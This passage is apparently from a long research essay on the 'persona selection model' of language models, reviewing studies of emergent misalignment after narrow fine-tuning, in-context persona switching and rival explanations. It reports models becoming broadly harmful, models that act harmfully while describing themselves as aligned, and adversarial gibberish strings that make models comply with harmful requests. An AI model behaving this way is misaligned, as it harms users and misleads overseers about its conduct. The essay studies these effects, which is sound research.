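Here $p$ is the probability that the model answers as the persona would, $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the strength of the steering. The researchers estimated the other four numbers from the data. The first, $b$, represents how strongly the model initially favours the persona.

Suppose that $b = -6$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1.5$ and $1 - \alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the model answers as the persona 15% of the time after 8 examples, 50% after 16 and 92% after 32. The change looks sudden, although the evidence has been building up since the first example. Steering towards the persona with strength 1 moves the halfway point from 16 examples to about 7, and steering away from it equally strongly moves it to about 28. The equation therefore predicts how many examples the switch will take at a given steering strength, whereas a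 verbal account on which both methods "strengthen the persona" predicts only the direction of the change.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using three dark personality types, such as psychopathy, and two kinds of nihilist as personas. They showed the model up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, then asked whether it would say statements such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want". They fitted the equation without the data from some steering strengths, then used it to predict the model's behaviour at those strengths. The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, and the predicted halfway points correlated with the real ones at 0.97.

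These predictions are much more exact than those of any verbal persona account. They are less risky than the correlations suggest, because the omitted steering strengths came from the same range as those used to fit the equation, and the persona and model were the same. Very strong steering did not have the effect the equation predicted, and steering had no clear effect on the model Phi-4-mini. The researchers considered only two options at a time, the persona and its absence, so they have not yet modelled a contest between a careless character and a malicious one.

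Another concern, which goes back to Newell, is that averages can hide how individual cases behave. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to averages over many prompts, and reported that it describes these averages better than it describes the raw data. If the model switched abruptly on each question, but after a different number of examples each time, the average would still be a smooth curve, as it is when people each learn in one sudden jump.

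### Networks that change strategy

Prompts don't change a network's parameters, but the boldest claim of the persona selection model is about training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, modelled training directly, using tasks much simpler than playing a character. In one task, a small network sees a series of balls drawn from one of many urns and has to predict the next ball. It can either memorise the urns used in training and work out which one the balls came from, or assume that any mixture is possible and count the balls.

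The two strategies give different answers, so an experimenter can tell them apart without looking inside the network. Suppose there are only two training urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 10%, and the first four draws are three red balls and one blue. A network that has memorised the urns assigns nearly all the probability to the first urn, and so gives an 89% probability that the next ball is red. A network that counts gives about 67%, if it starts with equal weight on every possible mixture.

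With few urns, the networks in the study memorised. With many, they counted. In between, they often learned to count first and switched to memorising later, which is odd, because memorising predicts the training data better all along. Wurgaft and colleagues explained this as a trade-off. They proposed that a network starts with a preference for simple strategies and gradually gives it up as evidence accumulates. The log odds of memorising over counting are then

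$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - C,$$

where $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and $C$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. That left three numbers to fit, $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and one that sets the size of the complexity penalty.

With those three numbers, the equation matched networks from 11 training runs, including combinations of urns and training time that the researchers hadn't used for fitting. In a second task, fitting lines to points, it accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. The equation also implied, without anyone having built this in, that the switch should come later with more urns, because memorising becomes more complex and has less of an advantage. The delay should grow faster than the number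 of urns. The networks behaved this way, although the last two switches observed strayed from the predicted times.

The discount here is of the same kind as in the equation for prompts, which gives a modeller some reason to use it for fine-tuning too. But the researchers knew the two strategies in advance because they had designed the tasks, whereas nobody has a list of the characters in a large language model. They also did not apply the model to sequences unlike those in training, which is where emergent misalignment occurs.

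### Preferences and mistakes in three games

A language model's choices can mislead an observer about its preferences, because it may also make mistakes. Suppose a player can keep a token worth 1 or pay it into a common fund, which returns 0.4 to the player and 0.8 to a partner. Paying in makes sense only if the player gives the partner's payoff more than about 43% of the weight and their own payoff the rest. A language model that pays in half the time might give its partner's payoff about that much weight and so be indifferent, or it might give it no weight and choose almost at random. If the partner's return rises to 1.5, the model should pay in much more often in the first case and about as often as before in the second.

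Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used many variations of this kind to estimate preferences and mistakes together. Their formula for what a player wants is

$$U = c_1\big[(1-s)X + sY\big] + c_2E - c_3\,|X - Y|,$$

where $X$ is the player's earnings, $Y$ is the partner's, $E$ is the effect on the environment, $s$ is the partner's share of the weight on earnings, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the weights on earnings, the environment and inequality. Five further numbers describe how the player falls short of getting what it wants. For example, one measures how reliably it picks the better option, and another how often it looks only one step ahead.

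They had three open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba play three games. One was a common fund like the one above, one required both players to pay in enough to avoid a shared loss, and one let them harvest a resource that could collapse. The partner was a script whose rule the model knew. The researchers also gave the models 24 sets of instructions about what to value. Within each game, the fitted formula predicted choices in new scenarios better than assuming that the models had the instructed values and played perfectly. It also predicted them better than a version that kept the instructed values and estimated only the mistakes, so the models' values seem to have departed from the instructions.

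The harder test was to use the numbers from one game unchanged in another. In most cases the transferred formula predicted a model's choices at least as accurately as the assumption of perfect play. This held for every transfer to the game about avoiding a loss, but the formula was slightly less accurate in a few others, such as from the harvesting game to the common fund for Meta's model. It always gave the actual choices a higher probability than the assumption of perfect play did, but this was easy, because that assumption gives almost no probability to mistakes. Its predictions of overall outcomes were mixed, and always worse in transfers from the harvesting game to the common fund.

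The estimated weights did not always match the instructions closely. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.98 in the loss-avoidance game but 0.42 in the harvesting game. A persona's priorities may depend on the situation more than a simple account of character suggests, or the formula may not separate the persona's motives properly in the harvesting game. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't uniquely separate preferences from mistakes. They also used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona, so they don't know how much rewording would change the estimates.

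### Predicting without refitting

In *If God Handed Us the Ground-Truth Theory of Memory*, Popov, who builds models of human memory, sets a very demanding standard for formal models. He asks how psychologists would recognise the true theory if they came across it, and answers that it would make exact predictions for each person in any new memory task. Researchers could not refit its parameters to the new task. At most, they could estimate each person's parameters beforehand from a separate, standard set of tests.

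Popov's example of success is the discovery of Neptune. Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's law implied, and the mathematician Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. In 1846 an astronomer in Berlin found the planet within about one degree of that position. Popov thinks most theories of memory, including his own, cover a single kind of task, and researchers fit the theories' parameters to each new data set. He thinks a good fit obtained this way often shows little more than that the theory could produce the data.

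None of the models above meets this standard. Bigelow and colleagues fitted four new numbers for each persona. But $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how a network learns from examples, which might not depend on the persona. In a test closer to Popov's, an experimenter could estimate them from the psychopath persona, estimate $b$ for the narcissist from the model's answers when it is given no examples, and predict how many examples the narcissist would need. Wurgaft and colleagues did better, since three numbers covered many training conditions, but they needed different numbers for each kind of task.

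Abels and colleagues came closest, because they moved all their numbers to another game. They also tried the other route that Popov allows, a standard set of tests. They gave the models fifteen economic choice tasks, most of them established in research on people, and used the answers to predict play in the games. Without persona instructions, the models' answers suggested that they valued a partner's earnings about as much as their own, but in the games they gave the partner almost no weight. Even in the final round, where planning ahead is irrelevant, they earned more for themselves than the tasks had predicted. For language models, another game was a better guide than a list of isolated choices, so Popov's standard set of tests has to be chosen carefully.

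### Doubts about the numbers

Critics worry that equations can make a vague idea look more exact than it is. Eronen and Bringmann raised this doubt about psychology, where researchers often don't know whether their tests measure what they claim to. "Competent", "careless" and "malicious" are also convenient labels, and no one has shown that a network contains three such characters rather than thirty, or that it contains characters at all. Writing a theory in symbols doesn't necessarily make it testable. *R$^2$A* (2026) expresses the persona selection model as an integral, over persona states, of the chance of selecting each state multiplied by the chance of the behaviour given that state. The equation usefully separates choosing a character from playing it well, but it is compatible with any behaviour until someone specifies the states and restricts the two probabilities.

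Formalising is also becoming easier. Wulff and Mata describe researchers who use language models to translate verbal theories into code, and others who have language models propose computational models and refine them based on how well they predict new data. They warn that this could produce many "superficially formal but theoretically weak models". The three-character calculation might be one of them. It was useful because its failures showed that the verbal account needs a discount on evidence and a separate way to learn skills.

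Another objection is that a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit anything. The three-character model has two free starting weights, three chances of writing insecure code, a discount, and a rate at which each character gives harmful answers to other questions. Suppose the malicious character, with 68% of the weight, gives harmful answers 30% of the time and the others never do. The model then gives harmful answers about 20% of the time, as Betley and colleagues found on their eight selected questions. Changing 30% to 9% gives the 6% they found on the larger set, so matching either figure is no evidence for the model.

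The remedy is to measure the numbers in separate experiments, as the researcher did in the study of mental multiplication that Newell praised. Before any fine-tuning, an experimenter could tell a model to write code as a careless programmer or as a malicious one, and count the flaws. She could then ask it unrelated questions in each role. The starting weights are harder to measure, because naming a character in a prompt changes its weight. But she could estimate them and the discount from one fine-tuning experiment, such as the one with the old bird names, and use them to predict the results of another. She would still have to assume that a character's starting weight is comparable across quite different lists of characters.

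A formal model can also predict well but explain little. Wulff and Mata discuss Centaur, a language model that researchers fine-tuned on the results of many psychological experiments. It predicts people's choices even in some tasks it wasn't trained on, but it is a large neural network whose workings nobody fully understands. Popov rejects theories of this kind. He regards accurate prediction as a sign of a good theory, but thinks a theory should also describe the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

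Bigelow and colleagues offer more than Centaur does, because they changed the network's activations and correctly predicted the result. But their equation has the form of a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that adds up several influences, so anyone could fit the same curve without believing that the model holds or updates beliefs. The Bayesian interpretation would need its own test. In their experiments, every example pointed towards the persona. If an experimenter mixed in examples that pointed the other way, Bayes' rule would give the same answer whatever order they came in. A model that mainly copied the most recent examples could fit the published curves and still give answers that depend on the order.

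## Whether persona accounts predict results or only explain them afterwards

Researchers can test an equation on data not used to fit it. A verbal account has no numbers to fit, but its defenders can still wait for a result before deciding what the account implies. Comparing the dates of the ideas and the results helps show how often this has happened with persona accounts.

### Ideas, results and dates

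The idea that language models simulate characters has been in print since 2022, when janus and Andreas wrote about it. In February 2026 Marks and colleagues used it to explain the first eight results below. In the last column, "none cited" means they mention no earlier prediction of the result, though somebody may have made one in private.

| Result | Idea in print | Result in print | Did anyone write the prediction down first? |
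|---|---|---|---|
| A model that has read that Pangolin answers in German does so when playing Pangolin | 2022 | 2023 | None cited |
| Training on insecure code makes a model broadly harmful | 2022 | 2025 | None cited, and the result surprised experts |
| The same code does no broad harm if the user asks for it | 2022 | 2025 | None cited |
| Old bird names bring out the nineteenth century, and the good Terminator turns evil in 1984 | 2022 | 2025 | None cited |
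| A "toxic persona" feature controls much of the harm | 2022 | 2025 | None cited |
| Chatbots claim to have human bodies and belongings | 2022 | 2025 | None cited |
| Base models already contain something like the Assistant Axis | 2022 | 2026 | None cited |
| Good depictions of AI in the pre-training text improve the assistant | 2025 | 2026 | Yes, in words |
| Training a chatbot to deny that it has instructions makes it lie more in general | 2026 | No published test known | Yes, in words |

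Only one of the eight results came after a written prediction, which was nostalgebraist's suggestion that models draw the Assistant's character from what people write about AI. The experiments on pre-training text only partly supported this suggestion, because the models that Tice and colleagues had improved still became broadly misaligned after training on each of three sets of bad examples.

The dates partly support the defenders, because the idea of simulated characters is older than all eight results and so wasn't invented to explain them. But the simulator account of 2022 was mostly about base models. To apply it to insecure code, we also have to assume that each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. This assumption probably wasn't new in 2026 either, but Marks and colleagues don't cite anyone who had used it to predict the effects of training on insecure code.

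The Terminator experiment is a borderline case. The experimenters probably predicted that a model trained on the good Terminator's lines would take on the character when told that the year is 1984, since it is hard to see why else they would have tried this. But they didn't publish the prediction beforehand, so readers can't tell how many similar ideas they tried without success.

### What the experts' surprise shows

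Betley and colleagues surveyed experts before publishing their paper on emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post that introduces further models with the same problem, reports that the experts' answers showed the result was highly unexpected. The post concludes that there is an alarming gap in our understanding of how models become aligned.

The survey is good evidence that the experts weren't using a theory that predicted the result. It is weaker evidence about what the existing theories implied, because people often don't work out the consequences of what they believe. Many of the experts may also never have taken the simulator account seriously. A more informative survey would record how respondents think of chatbots as well as what they expect to happen. If those who think of a chatbot as a character made better forecasts, the persona account would deserve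 some credit even though nobody had published the prediction.

A theory also gains more support from explaining a surprising result. Suppose experts would have given emergent misalignment a 5% chance. If it was 50% likely under the persona account, the result multiplies the odds in favour of the account by ten. But a sceptic can object that the account would have fitted the opposite result almost as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, and hardly any are malicious. If the trained model had stayed friendly and only become sloppy, a defender could have said that the account implied this. If emergent misalignment was really only 10% likely under the account, the result only doubles the odds.

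Defenders can reply that the training examples didn't look like ordinary carelessness, since one short piece of code after another was flawed. The account also only requires training to make malice more likely than it was before, not the most likely explanation. This is a fair reply, but the three-character calculation showed that the outcome depends on how often careless and malicious programmers write such code, and nobody had estimated that in advance.

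Very few people today use archaic names for birds, so a defender of the persona account would have struggled to explain a model that used them but otherwise behaved as if it were in the present. The bird names are therefore better evidence for the account than insecure code is, although both explanations came after the results.

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) repeated two experiments that used odd but harmless training data, one on unpopular aesthetic preferences and one on scatological themes. After this training, 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers from Llama 3.1 8B counted as misaligned. The persona account seems to predict almost no effect, because someone with unusual taste isn't obviously likely to wish people harm. A defender could answer that people who enjoy shocking others write this sort of thing. That may be right, but the explanation is easy to think of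 once the results are known. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking people who haven't seen the results to read a set of training data and describe its likely author.

They would also have to decide in advance how to score the answers. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judging models and cut-off points, the rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A theory that predicted 5% could pass or fail depending on the judging model and cut-off.

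### Mistakes that no person would make

If people wrote nearly all the text that the characters come from, a chat model should mostly behave like a person. Anthropic writes in *Persona selection model*, a short public summary of the theory, that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. Mistakes that no person would make are therefore a natural test of the account.

Some models that can do advanced mathematics claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that the equation was correct. It then told the user that the equation was incorrect, immediately reversed itself, and apologised for the confusion.

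Marks and colleagues think that in such cases the model is trying to play a competent Assistant and doing it badly. They compare this to a story in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. The author might want the character to be wrong, might not know the right temperature, or might be using the number for something else, such as a coded message to readers. Marks and colleagues would count only something like the coded message as evidence against their account.

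Persona accounts can reasonably allow for mistakes, so a mistake alone almost never counts against them. A critic would have to show that the wrong answers served a purpose unrelated to the character.

Limited ability can be tested separately, because it is a claim about the network and should hold whichever character is speaking. An experimenter could have the same model compare 9.11 with 9.9 as the Assistant, as a mathematics teacher in a story, and in the text of a school textbook. If the model got it wrong every time, the network would seem to lack the ability. If only the Assistant got it wrong, lack of ability couldn't be the reason. A defender of the persona account could then say that the model represents the Assistant as someone who makes this mistake. That is also a legitimate hypothesis, but a defender who can choose between it and limited ability after seeing the answers can explain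 away any mistake.

Marks and colleagues offer a more specific guess about 3 + 5 = 8. They think the model has learned that the Assistant is knowledgeable, but also that it answers "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because these look like trick questions. The model then behaves like an actor trying to follow contradictory directions. If so, it should also wrongly deny other true equations, and it should stop contradicting itself when asked "What is 3 + 5?" instead.

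Both predictions could fail, but success wouldn't show that a character was involved. McCoy and colleagues' approach would predict the same results if "No" is the usual answer to such questions in the training text. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter could add to the prompt that the user is a small child practising sums. A character who suspected a trick should then stop suspecting one, so the answers should change more than if they came from word frequencies.

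Strange inputs raise a similar problem. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used an automatic search to find strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests. It is hard to imagine a character who becomes more obliging after reading gibberish. Marks and colleagues suggest that the strings affect the model writing the character, much as getting an author drunk would affect a story. The search looked for strings that make a reply begin with words such as "Sure", after which the most natural continuation is to comply. This part of the explanation has independent support, since users can also get harmful answers by writing a compliant opening themselves, but it doesn't explain why gibberish produces that opening.

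Marks and colleagues found perhaps the most awkward case themselves. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a question about dice, one of the model's favourite kinds of task, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same pattern appeared across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, while the base model usually gave heads and tails about equal probability. Since the user was supposed to be writing, the Assistant's preferences shouldn't have mattered.

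Marks and colleagues list several possible explanations. The Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes. The model may have learned to write stories that turn out the way the Assistant would like. Or the network may have preferences of its own and use the Assistant as a mask, an idea that people often illustrate with a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction. Marks and colleagues admit that their observations do little to decide between such views. Until someone measures leakage, though, a researcher can assume as much of it as a result requires. If leakage is real, the model's other characters should also show the Assistant's preferences. An experimenter could estimate the size of this effect from one set of characters and check the estimate on another.

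### Tests since February 2026

Researchers have since tested the account on cases that Marks and colleagues didn't choose. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, from April 2026, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad example to test whether the resulting models behaved like a single harmful character. They asked each model 350 questions ten times each. They also asked whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one.

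| Bad examples used in training | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | How often the model chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Three of the models fit the persona account well. They did harm and described themselves as harmful, as a malicious character would if it were honest. The other three did harm but always picked the aligned description, and they tended to disown their harmful answers. The model trained on insecure code, asked to pick its own answer from a pair, recognised 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its most harmful ones. A small follow-up with Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split.

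The idea that these three models play a villain who lies about being one doesn't explain why the model trained on bad medical advice readily described itself as misaligned, since giving such advice without a warning is deceptive too. An early analysis of the models' activations suggests that training may be able to change harmful behaviour without changing self-description, or the reverse, because the directions that track the two were nearly at right angles within each model. Marks and colleagues never claimed that the Assistant would be consistent, so this doesn't refute them. But their account made no prediction about whether a model's self-description would match its behaviour, and someone who believes in a malicious character would naturally expect one.

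In *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues ran a more demanding test, asking whether anyone could read a set of training data and predict, before training, what would go wrong. They used 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. For each combination, a forecaster had to estimate the probability that the training would clearly make that misbehaviour more common. The final test used held-back data sets and models, including the five most capable models. The misbehaviour increased in about 22% of these cases.

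The researchers scored each forecaster by how often it gave a higher probability to a case where misbehaviour increased than to one where it did not. Guessing would score 50%. Leading models that only read the material and gave a forecast scored between 48% and 65%. Models that forecast changes in themselves did worse than guessing.

Chen and colleagues' own method scored 80%. An AI system reads the data and rates how coherently the data push a model towards each kind of misbehaviour. It gives higher ratings to what looks like a trait the model would adopt than to scattered noise. A formula fitted to results from weaker models then combines several measures into a forecast. The formula relied almost entirely on the highest of the 16 ratings, whichever misbehaviour it was for. The researchers included this measure because earlier studies had suggested that a broad misaligned persona drives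 emergent misalignment. If training strengthened only the behaviour in the examples, the rating for deception, for instance, should have been the best guide to whether deception would increase.

This is a real success at predicting results in advance, but not all of it supports the persona account specifically, because any theory on which harm spreads from one behaviour to others would also favour the highest rating. The improvement is also moderate. Giving every case a 22% chance would produce an average squared error of 0.172, and the method's was 0.134, about a fifth lower. The researchers measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used their ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real training set, the resulting models usually did better on those questions, but it was unclear whether the models did better in open conversation. A test of the persona account itself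 would compare forecasts from a rater who asks what sort of person would write the data with forecasts from one who asks only how harmful the data are.

Later work has also complicated the persona account's explanation of how to prevent the harm. A 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, examined three methods that developers use against emergent misalignment. The methods reduced it, but some misbehaviour remained and appeared only in response to particular prompts, including harmless ones. If the Assistant had simply become good again, a harmless prompt shouldn't make it misbehave. The account allows context to change which version of the Assistant a user meets, but it didn't predict which contexts would do so.

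Persona theorists could make riskier predictions by forecasting which harmful behaviours will increase, as well as the total amount of harm. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed. Malicious, careless and sarcastic characters should also differ in this way. If each of five behaviours could either increase or not, there would be 32 possible patterns, so predicting the right one would be much stronger evidence for a persona account than predicting that harm would go up.

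Researchers could also test whether the model really changes character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes training a model on harmful examples while also training it to match the base model's questionnaire answers when playing various characters. If the Assistant still turned harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, the model's selection of a different character could explain the change on its own. If the harm disappeared, damage to the model's ability to tell characters apart would seem to be part of the cause.

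### Lakatos on progress and decline

In a 1970 essay, the philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge a record like this. He thought we should judge a whole research programme, a series of theories that share a central idea, rather than each theory separately. Researchers protect the central idea by adjusting the auxiliary hypotheses around it, which Lakatos thought was acceptable. He called a programme progressive if its adjustments keep leading to predictions of new facts, some of which turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only explain facts that other people have already found.

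Newton's programme was progressive. Edmond Halley used it to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did, sixteen years after his death. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised country. It happened in Russia, and Marxists explained the failed prediction afterwards.

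Defenders of the persona programme can point out that its central idea suggested experiments that few other people had a reason to run, such as adding stories about good AI systems to the training text. They can also use an argument by Elie Zahar, a philosopher who worked with Lakatos, that an old fact can count as new for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory didn't explain, but Einstein's theory still deserved credit for explaining it in 1915. Similarly, nobody had emergent misalignment in mind when they developed the simulator account.

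Einstein's theory gave the size of the drift in Mercury's orbit and left him no freedom to adjust it. The persona account, by contrast, could have accommodated either a malicious model or a merely careless one. Defenders have since added assumptions about limited ability and leaking traits. These explain awkward cases that were already known, but none has yet led to a new prediction that has been confirmed. Taken alone, these adjustments look like the degenerating kind.

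Lakatos would probably not have advised giving up the programme, because he thought that young programmes need time and that researchers shouldn't abandon one until they have something better. The persona selection model got its name only in February 2026, and its central idea has correctly predicted the direction of a few results. Testing the prediction about chatbots that deny having instructions would take little compute with a small open-weight model, and a failed prediction would weaken the account somewhat.

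## Rival explanations of why narrow training makes models broadly harmful

Persona theorists explained emergent misalignment only after Betley and colleagues had found it, and other researchers can also explain it after the fact. In 2026 several groups proposed different explanations and tested them, mostly on open-weight models. The explanations all start from the same gap in the training data. Six thousand pieces of insecure code contain nothing about how to answer questions on marriage or politics, so a model could learn to write such code without otherwise changing.

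### Four accounts and what each implies

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as a shift in the Assistant's character. If they are right, the harmful character was in the model before the harmful training, and the model can still play its other characters as well as before, because only the choice of character has changed.

Davi Bastos Costa and Renato Vicente proposed a second process in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They suppose that a model has a mechanism for telling characters apart and keeping each one consistent, and that harmful training damages it. The model's notions of "assistant", "helpful" and "harmful" then merge. If so, the model should also get worse at playing characters unrelated to the Assistant, such as a Himalayan tour guide. They present this collapse as one part of emergent misalignment and accept that the Assistant character may also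 shift.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that models learn broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes this as the claim that the broad solution has a lower loss (the error that training reduces) and is more stable. The idea is plausible because a model trained on bad medical advice can fit its data by becoming harmful either in general or only on medical topics. The narrow solution requires the model to treat medicine differently from everything else, and doing so doesn't reduce the loss on any training example. This explanation doesn't assume that the model has learned any characters. If it is right, changing the training method should change how far the harm spreads, even with the same data.

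In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) think there is less to explain than the others suppose. On their distance account, the closer a prompt is to the bad training examples in the model's representations, the more the training affects the model's response to it. The harm should therefore fade with distance, and researchers should be able to predict where it will appear before they train the model.

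### Whether the harmful character was there beforehand

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf looked for the harmful character in a model that had received no harmful training, Qwen 2.5 14B. Nadaf had the model generate an answer, then ran that answer through the model twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the same speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description. The differences lay along similar directions in four unrelated domains, including code and sports. Their overlap was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random directions would overlap by less than 0.001.

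Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while deleting these directions from its activations at every step. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful, compared with none after fine-tuning with the deletion and 27.5% when random directions were deleted instead. Nadaf also added the directions to the original model. The rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 45.4% as Nadaf added them more strongly, while adding a random direction of the same size had no effect.

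The deletion is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. It gave harmful advice in the training domain 90% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and never after fine-tuning with the deletion. A model that hasn't learned to give bad advice has nothing to generalise, so all four accounts can explain why it stayed harmless. Nadaf also points out that the two measurements aren't independent, since both come from the same ratings of how aligned an answer is.

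Adding the directions gives better evidence against collapse as a complete explanation. The model's parameters were unchanged and at least 98% of its answers were coherent, yet it became more harmful than the fine-tuned one. So a model can act harmfully without being damaged by harmful training. The evidence would be stronger if Nadaf had also checked that the added directions left the model's other characters intact.

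Some of the character-shift account's predictions failed in the same study. Nadaf found that the loss curved about seven times as sharply along the harmful directions as along random ones. One might expect the reverse if a character moves easily during training because pre-training left the model nearly indifferent to movement in that direction. A well-known control from Betley and colleagues also failed. After short training runs on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code presented as teaching material, whereas the account predicts the opposite order. Effects are weak in models of this size, so this failure may not mean much.

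Nadaf also tested whether bad advice on four topics has a larger effect than the same amount of bad advice on one, as it should if the examples act as evidence about what kind of person the Assistant is. Training on four topics did have a larger effect than combining four separately trained models would suggest, by about 13 out of a total of 128. But a mixture of harmless examples on four topics produced an effect of 115 by itself, and the comparison with the combined models changed sign when Nadaf used a different version of the measure. After training on four topics, 26.9% of the models' answers were harmful, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one, though chance could explain this difference. The prediction therefore has only weak support.

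Drake and Eberstadt tested the simpler idea that fine-tuning merely wears away a model's earlier safety training. Fine-tuning on insecure code and on secure code moved Qwen 2.5 32B back towards its base version about equally. Only low-rank training on insecure code also moved the model towards a harmful persona, and only that training made it broadly harmful. They also took a harmful direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. This made 2.8% of the second model's answers harmful, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. The effect is small but consistent with a harmful persona that was present before post-training.

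### The same examples with different training methods

Fine-tuning can change every parameter of a model, but a cheaper method, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, is more common. It leaves each table of parameters $W$ alone and adds a restricted change,

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the rank. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000, full fine-tuning can adjust 25 million numbers independently, and LoRA at rank 1 can adjust 10,000. A low rank therefore leaves the model little room to build anything new.

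Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen 2.5 32B on the same 6,000 pieces of insecure code using LoRA at rank 32 and using full fine-tuning. With LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful, compared with 0.3% with full fine-tuning, which is about the rate for a model trained on secure code. The contrast held in four repeated runs. When they varied the LoRA rank, the share of harmful answers fell steadily from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, while the model's tendency to write insecure code generally became stronger.

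These results rule out the simplest form of the character-shift account. That form treats training as Bayesian conditioning on what the examples imply about the Assistant, so identical examples should have the same effect whatever the rank of the training method. A defender can say that full fine-tuning taught the model a skill and LoRA changed its character, since Marks and colleagues accept that training can do either. Defenders would then need to predict which will happen.

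Drake and Eberstadt think the harmful persona is a shortcut. A model with little room to change can reduce its loss on insecure code by becoming more like someone who would write it, while a model with more room can learn the narrow skill directly. To test this, they measured the slope of the loss as the activations move slightly towards the harmful persona. At the start of training on insecure code the slope was −0.52, so the move reduced the loss. After full fine-tuning it was −0.004, so the move made almost no difference. The slope for secure code was −0.37 at the start, however, so most of the benefit did not depend on the code being insecure.

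The shortcut idea combines and changes the character-shift and ease-of-optimisation accounts. Soligo, Turner and colleagues' claim that the broad solution is easier can't hold for every training method, because full fine-tuning went straight to the narrow solution. Broadly harmful answers never exceeded 0.75% of the total during that run, so the model didn't pass through a broadly harmful stage first.

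Bad medical advice behaved differently. After full fine-tuning on it, about 22% of answers were harmful. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that this advice already lies close to broad harm in the model's representations, so that fitting the advice takes the model there whatever the method. They first checked whether the advice is simply more blatant, but the most blatant data set, on extreme sports, produced only 6.4%. What did track the harm was the loss slope at the end of training:

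| Training data | Loss slope along the harmful persona | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, so a measure unrelated to harm would get the order right by chance about 4% of the time. But the researchers trained each model only once. They also measured the slope in the finished model, so this is not yet a forecast.

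Their account also does not easily explain why full fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly harmful, as Wang and colleagues found. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that code may lie closer to broad harm in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure this.

Drake and Eberstadt pushed a smaller Qwen model's activations away from the harmful persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Harmful answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, whereas pushing in random directions gave 15% to 19%. They think the optimiser compensated by relying on the persona more heavily. The increase occurred in all three runs, so it is probably real, but none of the accounts had predicted it. Nadaf had prevented the harm by deleting the directions, so two apparently similar interventions had opposite effects.

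### Measuring whether characters stay distinct

Costa and Vicente tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models. They compared the original version of each model, a version fine-tuned on insecure code, and a version fine-tuned on secure code. Each version answered every question on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ten times in the role of each of 100 characters. The questionnaire has 30 items, such as whether all children need to learn respect for authority, which people rate from 0 to 5.

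They used two measures. Moral susceptibility is how much the average answers differ from one character to another, and moral robustness is how stable a character's answers are when the model gets the same question again. If $\mu_{pq}$ is the average answer of character $p$ to question $q$, and $\sigma_{pq}$ is the standard deviation of that character's repeated answers, then

$$S = \text{average over } q \text{ of } \mathrm{SD}_p(\mu_{pq}), \qquad R = \frac{1}{\text{average of } \sigma_{pq}}.$$

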